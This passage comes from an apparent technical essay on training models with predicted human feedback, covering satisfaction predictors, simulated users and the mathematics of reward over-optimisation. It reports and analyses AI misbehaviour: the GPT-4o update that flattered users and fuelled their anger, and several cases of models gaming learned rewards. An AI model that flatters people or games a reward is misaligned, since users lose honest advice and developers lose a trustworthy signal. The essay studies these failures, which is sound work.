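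Ultes (2020), in *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs*, trained a neural network to predict these ratings on 200 of the calls. Its inputs are facts about each turn, such as whether speech recognition succeeded, the recogniser's confidence score, and whether the system had to repeat its question, but none of the words. Any spoken dialogue system can provide these facts, so Ultes could use the network as a reward in five other domains: hotels and restaurants in Cambridge, hotels and restaurants in San Francisco, and laptops.

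If q is the predicted quality at the end of a dialogue with T turns, the reward is

R = 5 · (q − 1) − T

One point of predicted quality is therefore worth five turns. The network's average accuracy over the five ratings was 54%, compared with 69% for people doing the same task, but 94% of its predictions were within one point. An earlier testing method gave 75% accuracy, but it allowed turns from the same call to appear in both the training and the test data, so the network could recognise calls it had already seen.

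The next table compares this reward with the usual one, which gives 20 points for completing the task and subtracts one point for each turn. The figures are averages over the five domains, and all users were simulated. The error rate is how often the simulation garbled what the user said.

| Error rate | Task success, usual reward | Task success, quality reward | Predicted quality, usual reward | Predicted quality, quality reward | Turns, usual reward | Turns, quality reward |
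|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 98% | 3.31 | 3.48 | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| 15% | 92% | 91% | 3.02 | 3.20 | 7.1 | 6.5 |
| 30% | 83% | 82% | 2.78 | 2.97 | 8.2 | 7.7 |

Calculating the usual reward requires knowing what the user wanted, which is possible only in simulations and paid experiments. The quality reward doesn't require this, and training on it still led to almost the same rate of task success. This is the most useful finding, because task success is computed independently of the network that predicts quality. The higher predicted quality is weaker evidence, because the same network supplied the reward and scored the results, and simulated users have no opinions to compare the scores with. Ultes points out that an earlier study with real users, which used an older estimator, supported the general approach.

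An estimator that reads the words of the conversation transferred much less well. Rojas-Barahona (2021), in *Is the User Enjoying the Conversation?*, trained one on 400 Let's Go calls and used it in the same reward formula. On held-out bus calls it was about as accurate as Ultes's network, at 55%. As a reward for simulated bus enquiries with six search criteria, it raised task success from 81% to 97%. In a preliminary test on Cambridge restaurants, success was only 44%, compared with 99% for the usual reward. Accuracy on bus calls could not have shown which of the two estimators would work elsewhere, because it was nearly the same for both. The kind of input mattered, because a repeated question is a bad sign in any domain, whereas the words of a bus enquiry have little to do with restaurants.

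Users can differ as much as domains do. In *DEUS*, Li, Park and colleagues (2021) built simulated users with different definitions of satisfaction and tested how a system trained for one performs with another. The first user's satisfaction depended only on completing the task in few turns. A dialogue system trained on this satisfaction function completed 87.9% of its tasks.

The second user disliked being given or asked for many details at once. This user starts each conversation with one point of patience for each detail and each domain in the task. Each turn uses up one point, plus one for every detail the system mentions or requests. A task with six details in two domains starts with 8 points. If the system keeps asking for two details at a time, each turn uses up 3, and the user gives up on the third turn. With this user, the same system completed 11.1% of its tasks.

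Only part of the fall is due to satisfaction, because the second user also answered only one question per turn, so conversations took longer and more of them reached the maximum length. Li, Park and colleagues then estimated the second user's satisfaction function from the failed and successful conversations and retrained the system on the estimate, which raised success to 40.5%. The estimate was close to the truth (for example, it put the penalty for each turn at 1.79 when the actual penalty was 2), so errors in predicting satisfaction probably explain little of the remaining gap. The gap may remain because a user who takes in one detail at a time and has limited patience is hard to serve.

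### Predicted survey answers on video platforms

A video platform has to rank videos for each user, including videos for which it has no survey answers from that user. YouTube describes how it came to predict those answers. It first recommended videos that people were likely to click on, but many clicked and left at once, so in 2012 it also began using watch time. Views immediately fell by 20%. People sometimes regret the hours they spend on videos, so YouTube began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts watch time as "valued" only if the rating is four or five.

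Since few viewers fill in these surveys, YouTube trained a model to predict how everyone would have answered. YouTube keeps some of the real answers out of training to check the predictions. Those answers come only from people who fill in surveys, so the check can't reveal whether the model is wrong about people who ignore them. The account gives no figure for the model's accuracy.

YouTube has since given satisfaction more prominence. Its help page for creators lists two goals for the recommendation system: helping viewers find videos they want to watch and maximising long-term satisfaction. In 2025, Search Engine Journal quoted YouTube's Todd Beaupré as saying that the company wants to know how viewers feel about the time they spend, as well as what they do. Creators cannot see the survey results for their own videos because, a YouTube employee told Social Media Today, a single video often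 gets too few answers to be useful. For such videos, a satisfaction score used in ranking has to come almost entirely from the predictor.

In *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (2020), Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues at Google studied a large commercial recommendation system where users answered about 2% of surveys. Response rates were higher where satisfaction was higher, so a predictor trained on the answers would overestimate the satisfaction of users who seldom respond.

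One way to correct for uneven response rates is to give more weight to answers from people who were unlikely to respond. Suppose that 1,000 satisfied and 1,000 dissatisfied people see a survey, and that 3% of the first group and 1% of the second answer it. The company gets 30 satisfied answers and 10 dissatisfied ones, so it would estimate that 75% of users are satisfied when the true figure is 50%. Weighting each answer by 1 divided by the person's probability of responding corrects this, since 30/0.03 and 10/0.01 are both 1,000.

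In practice, the company does not know these probabilities. Christakopoulou and colleagues trained a second predictor to estimate them from information about the user, the item and the situation. The correction works to the extent that this information explains who responds. If it does not distinguish the satisfied people in the example from the dissatisfied ones, the second predictor gives them all a probability of 2%, and the estimate stays at 75%. The researchers also limited how large or small the weights could become, which makes training more stable but leaves some of the bias in place.

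In a live A/B test, ranking with the corrected predictions reduced unsatisfying use overall. It fell most among people who rarely answered surveys, as one would expect if the correction worked, but rose slightly among those who answered most often. The paper doesn't define its measure of unsatisfying use, which could itself be biased if it came from surveys. Yildiz and colleagues (2019) point out in *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* that the version of a product people receive can affect whether they respond. If a new version drives annoyed users away before the survey appears, average measured satisfaction rises even though nobody is happier. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because the people who respond can still differ between versions.

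Kuaishou's survey has a similar gap. It asks "Are you satisfied with this video?", with the options satisfied, dissatisfied and uncertain, and appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point. The delay ensures that people have seen enough to judge, but anyone who swipes away sooner is never asked, and those viewers are probably among the least satisfied.

Li, He and colleagues also object that developers usually train a satisfaction predictor separately and then plug it into the recommendation system or its reward, so it cannot keep adapting as new survey answers arrive. Kuaishou instead trains its ranking model on the answers as they come in. The answers update a small, separate set of parameters, because the far more numerous clicks and watch times would otherwise outweigh them. The researchers report that this raised measured satisfaction in A/B tests.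 The system still has to generalise from a few users' answers to everyone else, but the ranking model no longer has a fixed predictor to exploit.

### Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o update

Chatbot users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, which is quicker than a survey but still optional. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It had trained the update partly with a new reward based on these ratings. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to please people at the expense of honesty or good advice. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

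The table separates the statements in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) that are matters of record from those that are the company's interpretation.

| What OpenAI established | What OpenAI inferred |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data | User feedback can favour agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the change |
| It also changed how the model used memory and recent data | Each change "may have played a part" when combined with the others |
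| The released model was noticeably more sycophantic | Together, the changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check |
| Users in a small A/B test seemed to like it | The test lacked the right measures to detect sycophancy |

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It published no comparison between versions trained with and without the thumbs reward, which would directly show how much that reward contributed. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier OpenAI statement, was less guarded and said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

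OpenAI also doesn't say how it turned the ratings into a reward. Since no user has rated the answers the model writes during training, the most likely method is a reward model trained on past ratings, like Meta's predictor of heart reactions.

Adding a predicted rating to the reward can change which answer training favours, even when the main reward stays the same. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering answer 0.8, while the predicted rating gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the predicted rating has a weight of 0.3, the totals are 1.15 and 1.07, and training favours the honest answer. With a weight of 0.6, the totals are 1.30 and 1.34, and training favours the flattering one.

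Even a perfect predictor of ratings could have produced this failure, because it would have rewarded agreeable answers if users really do give them more thumbs-up. The A/B test was also unlikely to reveal the problem, because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and usage, which are the same as, or closely related to, the reactions that training had encouraged. New expert ratings would expose any errors Ultes's estimator made in predicting what an expert would say, whereas more thumbs-up data would only have confirmed that people liked the new GPT-4o.

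Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who were not rating individual answers, said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because test results and user reactions were positive. It now says it will block a release over such problems even when A/B tests look good, and will test for sycophancy before releasing a model.

OpenAI also plans to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This is harder to use as a reward, because the outcome is known only weeks after the answer and depends on many other things. Gao and colleagues describe a similar conflict between short-term and long-term measures in XiaoIce, a Microsoft social chatbot designed to have long conversations. Adding skills that completed tasks quickly shortened individual conversations, but its developers expected people to find it more useful and come back more often.

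### Language models in the role of the user

A simulated user can react to a new answer immediately and continue the conversation, so developers can observe consequences that a rating of a single answer leaves out. The simulated users in the dialogue studies above followed rules written by hand. Developers now often use a language model as the simulated user, with instructions about who the user is and what they want.

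Wu, Galley and colleagues used this method in *CollabLLM* (2025). An ordinary reward model scores one reply at a time, which favours answering at once over asking what the user meant. In CollabLLM, a simulated user responds to each candidate reply and the conversation continues for a few turns. The reward depends on how well the task turns out, how much text the user has to read and write, and another language model's rating of how engaging the conversation is. A reply's value is its average reward over several simulated continuations, so a clarifying question can score highly if the conversation after it goes well.

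Wu and colleagues also tested the trained model with 201 people. It raised their satisfaction ratings by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%. This is stronger evidence than most work with simulated users provides, because the participants had no part in the training and the time saved does not depend on anyone's opinion.

In *RLVER* (2025), Wang, Ma and colleagues used a simulated user's feelings as the reward. The simulated user has a personality and a problem to talk about, and produces an emotion score as the conversation goes on. Training on this score raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 13.3 to 79.2 on an empathy test. But the test scores also come from simulated users, so they show that the model learned to satisfy simulated users but not how people would respond.

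Language models trained as assistants imitate users poorly. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, note that real users phrase requests carelessly, leave things out, and add details as they go. Models trained to be clear and thorough tend to play users who are clear and thorough too, and the researchers found that better assistants were worse at simulating users. They instead trained a model on the users' side of real conversations. In mathematics and programming tasks, GPT-4o's success rate was 74.6% with an ordinary simulated user and 57.4% when this model played the user. An assistant trained only with ordinary simulated users would get little practice with vague or incomplete requests.

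A simulated user's satisfaction score can also add very little information to its actions. *Beyond Action Imitation* (2026) describes a simulated user for online advertising that gives a satisfaction score from 1 to 4 and a reason. Its instructions state that a click or purchase normally implies a score of at least 3, and that negative feedback normally implies a 1. Any other combination needs an explanation, such as an accidental tap. These rules keep the output consistent, but they also mean that the click largely determines the score. YouTube stopped relying on clicks alone because people often clicked on videos that turned out not to be what they wanted, and the simulator's instructions treat that case as an exception.

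## How prediction errors and distribution shift reach the trained model

The live tests of adverts, notifications and chatbots measured what people did after a model had trained on predictions, but they show little about how the predictor's errors, f(x) − h(x), contributed to the outcome. Part of that contribution can be worked out mathematically. Evidence about the rest comes mostly from experiments that use a large reward model in place of the human, so that researchers can look up the "true" score of every output.

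### Errors in a target

Suppose a developer uses predicted reading times as targets for training another model. Random errors, meaning those unrelated to anything the trained model can detect in a text, largely cancel out. If each prediction is typically off by 15 milliseconds, and the trained model in effect learns one average from 100 similar texts, that average is off by about 15/√100 = 1.5 milliseconds. With 10,000 texts, it is off by about 0.15 milliseconds. The texts must be different, because running the predictor again on the same text produces the same error. A large model that trains for long enough on a few texts can also memorise their individual errors.

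A systematic error depends on some feature of the text. If the predicted times for machine-written news are all 5 milliseconds too low, the average over a million such articles is still 5 milliseconds too low. A flexible model learns to reproduce this error, and training it on more predictions only makes it do so more exactly. A model that could not tell machine-written from human-written text would spread the error over both.

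Predictions vary less than the behaviour they predict, an effect called shrinkage. A predictor that minimises squared error stays close to the average when it has little information, and if it explains a share R² of the variance in behaviour, the standard deviation of its predictions is √R² times that of the behaviour. The gaze model of Säuberli and colleagues explained 35.5% of the variance in reading time, so its predictions should have about 60% of the real spread. A word on which readers spent two standard deviations longer than average would get a prediction about 0.7 standard deviations above average. A model trained on these predictions learns to underestimate the difficulty of hard words. Stretching the predictions back to the human spread would raise their mean squared error by a quarter.

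### When the prediction is a reward

A reward matters only through comparisons between outputs, so some errors that would spoil a training target are harmless in a reward. A predictor that rates every reply 0.1 too high still ranks the replies correctly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that selecting by a score that ranks replies correctly cannot systematically lower the true reward. Shrinking all the differences between scores by the same factor also preserves the ranking, but it can slow learning. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that reinforcement learning is slow, even with a perfect ranking, when the reward model gives similar scores to all the replies a language model is likely to write. Their lower bound on training time is proportional to the variance of the scores to the power −1/3, so cutting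 the spread to a tenth, and therefore the variance to a hundredth, raises the bound about 4.6-fold.

Developers usually rescale rewards, which undoes uniform shrinkage. Rescaling helps less when the predictor separates some replies well but barely distinguishes the ones the model currently writes. Razin and colleagues found cases where training on an imperfect reward model worked better than training on the true reward, because the imperfect model's scores were further apart.

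Random errors, by contrast, become more harmful in a reward. The simplest case is best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n replies to the same message, a predictor scores them, and the program returns the one with the highest score. Let V be a reply's true value, in standard deviations from the average reply, and let its score be

S = V + ε

where ε is a Gaussian error independent of V. If S and V have a correlation of r, the standard deviation of the score is 1/r. At r = 0.6 that is 1.67, and the error's own standard deviation is 1.33.

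The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.766 standard deviations above the mean. The winning reply's score therefore averages 1.766/0.6 = 2.94, but its true value averages only 1.766 × 0.6 = 1.06. The remaining 1.88 is error. Selection favoured replies whose errors happened to be positive, even though the predictor had no upward bias. Similarly, the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses this "winner's curse" to explain why true value falls short of optimised scores.

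| Replies to choose from | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.72 | 0.62 | 1.10 |
| 16 | 2.94 | 1.06 | 1.88 |
| 100 | 4.18 | 1.50 | 2.67 |
| 1,000 | 5.40 | 1.94 | 3.46 |

The gap keeps widening, but so does the true gain. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. With Gaussian errors and both averages set to zero,

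E[V | S = s] = s · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(ε))

which here is 0.36 · s. A higher score always means a higher true value on average, so this kind of error wastes part of the optimisation without ever reversing it.

The gap itself disappears if the predictor is calibrated, meaning that each score equals the average true value of all replies with that score. Multiplying S by 0.36 produces such a score. The ranking doesn't change, so the program picks the same reply, but the winner's score is now 1.06, which is correct. The calibrated score has a standard deviation of 0.6, less than the true value's. This shrinkage distorted the prediction when it was used as a target, but it keeps a reward from overstating the winner's true value. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove without assuming Gaussian errors that if the score is the expected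 true reward given the data, the average score after selection equals the average true reward.

A predictor that is calibrated on familiar inputs is right on average across the mix of replies that get the same score, but training can change that mix. Suppose that half the replies with a score of 0.7 would satisfy 80% of people and the other half would satisfy 60%. The average is 70%, so the predictor is calibrated at 0.7. If training makes the less satisfying kind more common, the score stays at 0.7 while satisfaction falls towards 60%.

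### Heavy-tailed errors

The reassuring result for Gaussian errors depends on how rare very large errors are. With a standard deviation of 1, a Gaussian error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10. A reply with an extreme score is therefore probably a good reply with a moderately large error rather than a mediocre reply with a huge one. If the probability density of large errors instead falls only as 1/x⁴, an error of 9 is 1.5 times as likely as an error of 10, and an error of 99 is only 4% more likely than an error of 100. A mediocre reply is then almost as likely as a good one to score 100, so that score carries almost no information about quality.

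Errors of this sort are heavy-tailed: the probability of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) analysed best-of-n selection as n grows, assuming that true values have an upper limit and that errors are independent of them. With Gaussian errors, the selected reply approaches the best possible one. With Laplace errors, whose density falls exponentially, the gain levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, the selected reply's true value rises at first, then falls back to that of a reply picked at random.

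Selection can even do worse than a random pick if the size of the predictor's errors depends on the quality of the reply. If a predictor is precise about good replies and erratic about bad ones, the highest scores go to bad replies whose errors happen to raise their scores a lot, even though all the errors are Gaussian. In simulations of this case, Gui and colleagues found that selection failed even though the predictor ranked up to 83% of pairs correctly. But a heavy tail need not harm selection if it comes from the good replies. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that selection can keep improving when correct answers dominate the extreme scores.

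*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved a similar result for reinforcement learning with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. If a model learns to produce a reply with a score of 10,000 once in every thousand outputs and otherwise behaves as before, its average score rises by ten points. When errors are heavy-tailed, such scores are not very improbable under the starting model, so the penalty is small, and rarer, more extreme scores can make it as small as one likes. The average true value need not improve. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, loosening the penalty does raise the true value.

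Kwa and colleagues also looked at the scores two open reward models gave to thousands of texts. On text written by a Llama chat model, the scores looked roughly normally distributed, which suggests light-tailed errors. But they expect real errors to depend on quality, so their favourable theorem doesn't cover actual systems.

### What 57% accuracy is worth

Developers usually report how often a reward model ranks a pair correctly, not its correlation with true value. If scores and true values are jointly normal, the two are related by

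accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

because this is the probability that the difference in score and the difference in true value have the same sign. The correlation of 0.6 used above corresponds to an accuracy of 70%. Meta's ad predictor, at 57%, corresponds to r = sin(0.07π), or about 0.22.

Picking the best of 16 texts with that predictor would raise the true value by an average of 0.22 × 1.77, or about 0.39 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the gain from a perfect predictor. If the true click-through rates of different texts for one advert had a standard deviation of 10% of their average (an invented figure), the average gain would be about 4%. Most individual choices would be little better than a guess, but an advertiser with millions of views would still get roughly the average gain overall.

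Reinforcement learning may work better with a weak predictor than this suggests. An update changes habits that the model applies to many adverts, such as mentioning a price, so the random errors in thousands of scores partly cancel when training determines which habits to reinforce. Systematic errors add up instead, because a habit that the predictor overrates receives extra reward every time.

The 57% probably understates the predictor as well, because chance made some of the click labels in the test wrong. If the label is right in a share q of pairs, and label errors are unrelated to the predictor's errors, a predictor with true accuracy a will appear to have an accuracy of

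q · a + (1 − q) · (1 − a)

In the earlier example of two adverts with 2,000 views each, the worse text wins 36% of the time. If all pairs were like that, a perfect predictor would seem to be right only 64% of the time, and a measured accuracy of 57% would mean a true accuracy of 75%. Real pairs vary in how closely matched the texts are and how many views they get, so the 75% is only an illustration. The formula also doesn't account for labels that are wrong in a consistent direction, for instance because the delivery system showed one text to more interested viewers.

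Noisy labels do less harm in training than in testing, because a reward model fitted to many comparisons averages over them. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on 300,000 comparisons with 33.6% of the labels randomly flipped. The gain still grew with the amount of data almost as it did with clean labels, though it followed the predicted curve slightly less closely.

### Inputs the predictor did not learn from

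Everything so far assumes that the predictor scores texts like those it learned from. Training changes what the model writes, so the errors that matter are the ones on its new outputs. Let w(x) be the density ratio, which is how many times more often the new model produces text x than the old source of texts did. An average over new texts equals an average over old texts weighted by w, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

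E_new |f − h| ≤ √E_old[w²] · √E_old[(f − h)²]

The average error on new texts is at most the root-mean-square error on old texts multiplied by the square root of the mean squared density ratio. If a satisfaction predictor has a root-mean-square error of 0.1 on old texts and the mean squared density ratio is 25, its average error on new texts can reach 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. An error that large could make the predictor useless if scores range from 0 to 1.

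One way to get this ratio is for the new model to write only a particular 4% of the old texts, each 25 times as often as before. In the worst case, the predictor is off by 0.5 on exactly those texts and perfect on all the others. Its root-mean-square error on the old data would then be only 0.1, and 96 out of 100 test cases would show no error at all. The errors may instead be spread evenly, but using the predictor as a reward makes the worst case more likely because training favours texts with inflated scores.

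For best-of-n selection, the mean squared density ratio is n²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2. The worst-case error is multiplied by the square root of this ratio, which is 2.9 for the best of 16 and 5 for the best of 50, the factor in the example. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) derives the resulting trade-off. A larger n makes a very good reply among the candidates more likely, but the possible loss from prediction errors grows with √n. In the paper's experiments with school mathematics problems, accuracy first rose with n and then fell.

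The usual penalty on the average logarithm of the density ratio (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) does not keep the squared ratio small. Suppose the trained model gives 1% of its output to a text that had a probability of one in a hundred million under the old source. The divergence is only about 0.13, while the mean squared ratio is about 10,000. If no error can exceed 1, this text adds at most 0.01 to the average error, because it makes up only one output in a hundred. If errors have no limit, the result is the heavy-tailed failure again. For text that the old source never produced, the ratio is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. The gaze-guided stories that turned repetitive at extreme weights were roughly in this situation.

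Even a change in how the program presents a familiar text can give a predictor input unlike its training data. Gui and colleagues had a reward model score 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When the model received the problem and the answer together, accuracy peaked when it picked the best of 64 answers and hardly fell with more. When it received the answer alone, accuracy peaked at the best of 4 and had dropped by six percentage points by the best of 256. There was no clear drop when the researchers kept the original chat format but blanked out the question, so much of the drop may have come from the unfamiliar format rather than the missing question.

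h(x) itself changes when the predictions are applied to new people, unlike when they are applied only to new texts. The predictions can therefore be badly wrong even if the density ratio is 1 everywhere. The bound then needs an extra term for the average difference between the two groups' responses, which cannot be estimated from the first group's data alone, however much there is.

Deploying the trained model may also change how people behave. Suppose 5% of users click on notifications that end in a question and 3% click on the rest. Training against a predictor that has learned this will teach the model to write more questions. Once every notification ends in a question, users may tire of them and the click rate may fall to 3%, but the predictor will still predict 5%. It was accurate under the earlier conditions, but its data contains no examples of users who receive only questions.

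### When outputs become the next round's data

Companies usually train in repeated rounds, in which they release a model, log what happens, retrain the predictor on the new logs and start again. Whether this corrects a prediction error or entrenches it depends on where the new labels come from.

In the earlier example, two replies would each satisfy 60% of people, but the predictor scores them 0.58 and 0.70. One round of reinforcement learning at β = 0.1 raises the overrated reply from 50% of outputs to 77%. The company logs 1,000 new conversations, about 770 with the overrated reply and 230 with the other. If it asks all those users whether they were satisfied and retrains the predictor on their answers, both scores move towards the true rate of 0.60. If few users answer and the company fills the gaps with the old predictor's output, the score of 0.70 remains. A second round, starting from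 the current model, then raises the overrated reply to 92% of outputs, and a third raises it to 97%.

By then the loop has repeated the error and made the other reply so rare that 1,000 conversations contain only about 27 examples of it. Even if the company begins to survey everyone, its estimate of the share of people satisfied by that reply will have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, which makes the error hard to detect.

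*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) measured the more favourable version of the loop, in which every round uses fresh labels. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the annotators. In each of four rounds, it compared new replies to 1,000 instructions, a much smaller reward model learned from those comparisons, and a small language model was trained on the smaller reward model's scores.

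In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the language model's divergence from its starting point reached about 200. In the fourth round, it stayed positive at that divergence for every method of combining comparisons across rounds. Keeping the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

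Starting each round from the original language model was most reliable, although it threw away earlier progress. Models that continued from the previous round's result often failed to recover from early over-optimisation, even with a better reward model, partly because long training had left little variety in their outputs. If a company keeps updating the same chatbot, correcting the predictor may therefore not be enough to correct the chatbot.

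### Experiments on over-optimisation

Measuring over-optimisation with human raters would take an enormous number of ratings, because each measurement needs new ones. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the raters. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of replies. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models and used the gold model's scores as the true ones. Wolf and colleagues later borrowed this arrangement.

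The predicted score kept rising, and the gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

- d · (α − β · d) for best-of-n selection
- d · (α − β · log d) for reinforcement learning

where α describes how fast the score improves at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation sets in. (This β is unrelated to the weight of the penalty.) The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the formula using n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

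Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the fall. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. A larger language model did not over-optimise more than a smaller one. The penalty for drifting worked like stopping early, ending training at a better point on the same curve.

Independent Gaussian errors can't produce a fall, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the fall mainly to inputs outside the reward model's training data. They give answer length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model learns that longer is better without limit. That is correct for answers like those in the data, but becomes an error when the language model starts writing answers longer than any of them, where extra length no longer helps.

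The fall is common but not inevitable. Khalaf and colleagues showed that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward in best-of-n selection has at most one turning point as n increases, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

In a 2026 paper, Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale and with other kinds of reward. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and selected among up to 8,192 replies per prompt. They recorded the highest true gain each reward model produced before over-optimisation set in. This peak grew in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises √log M by only 40%. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well as its square root, but returns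 diminish quickly in either case. Their theory also implies that the safe distance from the starting model grows only with log M, so doubling the data allows very little extra optimisation.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a classic pattern in reinforcement learning on medical questions, where the rewards were based on rubrics (lists of criteria for a good answer). The score on a separate, harder medical test peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the training score kept rising, to 72%. On science questions, the independent score fell 22 points from its peak. Rubric rewards share a weakness with behaviour predictors, even though they don't predict what people would do, because the model can raise its score in ways that the people who wrote the criteria didn't anticipate.

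An average can also hide the damage. *CriticHack* (2026) describes simulated robots trained on a learned visual reward. They succeeded at the task more often, but one specific kind of failure also became more common, and a check for a falling true score would have missed it. Similarly, Meta's heart-trained chatbot gained hearts but began saying "bye" for no reason.

Gui and colleagues found that selecting answers with existing reward models rarely reduced accuracy. They tested 13 models on five sets of problems with checkable answers, having each model choose among up to 32 answers. Only four of the 65 combinations showed clear harm, all of them in programming. In one, accuracy peaked with two candidates and then fell by 5.9 percentage points by 32. In the other three, the reward model chose worse than a random pick from the start, and the losses reached 7.6 to 17.1 points. However, choosing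 the best of 32 answers is mild optimisation, and the answers all came from models that had not trained against these rewards.

### Why earlier validation does not carry over

Meta's heart predictor had a correlation of 0.95 with past measurements across ten chatbot versions. Such agreement gives developers good reason to trust a predictor, but none of those versions had trained on its score, and a small model shows why that matters.

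Suppose the predicted score is warmth + 2 × farewells, while people's real response depends on warmth alone. If the ten versions differ in warmth but all say goodbye equally often, the score and the response have a correlation of 1 across them, so the test cannot detect the mistake about farewells. A model is then optimised on this score. If warmth and farewells are independent and normally distributed with equal variance in the starting model's replies, the optimum under the usual penalty shifts each in proportion to its weight in the score. For every unit of warmth, the model adds two units of farewells, and the score rises by 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. Only one of those five points comes from warmth, which is all that affects people's real response.

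Optimisation changes whatever raises the score, including features that no earlier version had changed. A predictor's accuracy on ordinary updates, which vary only what the developers happened to change, may therefore not hold under optimisation. Accuracy on a fixed collection of replies has the same limitation, and Razin and colleagues warn that it may be misleading when the trained model's own outputs differ from that collection.

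Studies disagree about how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the language model trained on it. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found only a weak link, and reward models of similar accuracy produced language models that performed quite differently. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that accuracy was the best available predictor of how much people liked the trained model. It also reports that a reward model's weaker results were more informative than its average, which makes sense if training can exploit any weak area.

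*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) suggests part of the reason for the disagreement. Scores on the benchmark correlated well with the results of best-of-n selection, because selection picks from replies that an unoptimised model wrote. The correlation was weaker after reinforcement learning. Results could be much worse when the reward model and the language model came from different model families, so the top-ranked reward model was not always the best for training.

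Even testing a predictor under optimisation only shows how it performs at the amount of optimisation tested. Suppose the predictor is badly wrong about replies it scores in the top 0.1% and reliable about the rest. The highest-scoring of 32 replies has about a 3% chance of falling in that top 0.1%, so a trial with 32 replies would probably not reveal the problem. With 1,000 replies, the chance rises to about 63%.

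## How much human information a predicted signal carries

A predictor can be accurate even if it draws on little data from the people it describes. For example, the rule that long words take longer to read predicts reading times fairly well, and a developer can apply it without eye-tracking data. A developer who trains on predictions therefore needs to know where the information in them came from, as well as how large their errors are.

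### The information argument

Once training has fixed the predictor f, its output depends only on the input x. Suppose that a new person is about to read a text. Anyone who has the text and the predictor can compute f(x) before the person arrives, so f(x) reveals nothing about this person's response that x did not already reveal. Writing I(A; B | C) for the information that A and B share once C is known,

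I(H; f(x) | x) = 0

Adding random numbers to the output changes nothing, because they have no connection with the person either.

The predictor can still contain knowledge about people in general that the trained model lacks. That knowledge came from the recordings used to train it and from its designers' choices, such as what to measure and which features to include. The data processing inequality limits how much of it can reach the trained model. Mutual information, I(X; Y), is the average reduction in uncertainty about X from learning Y. If Z is computed from Y, with no other access to X, then

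I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

*Divergence, Entropy, Information* (Chodrow, 2017) illustrates mutual information with playing cards. When the four suits are equally likely, there are 2 bits of uncertainty about a card's suit, and learning its colour removes 1 bit. The same arithmetic applies to a survey question with four equally likely answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". If a company's log records only whether the person agreed, it contains 1 bit of information about their answer. A language model could expand the log entry into a page of detailed opinions, but the page would still contain at most 1 bit about which answer the person chose.

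The proof is short. The information that Y and Z together hold about X can be split up in either order:

I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z)

Since Z comes from Y alone, the second term is zero. The last term cannot be negative, so I(X; Z) cannot exceed I(X; Y).

If X is the true average responses h, Y is the recordings D, and Z is the model M trained on predictions computed from D, the inequality becomes I(h; M) ≤ I(h; D). Huang and Hollenstein's 18 million predicted reading times cannot contain more information about how people read than the recordings of 54 readers did, apart from anything the predictor's design or pretraining supplied.

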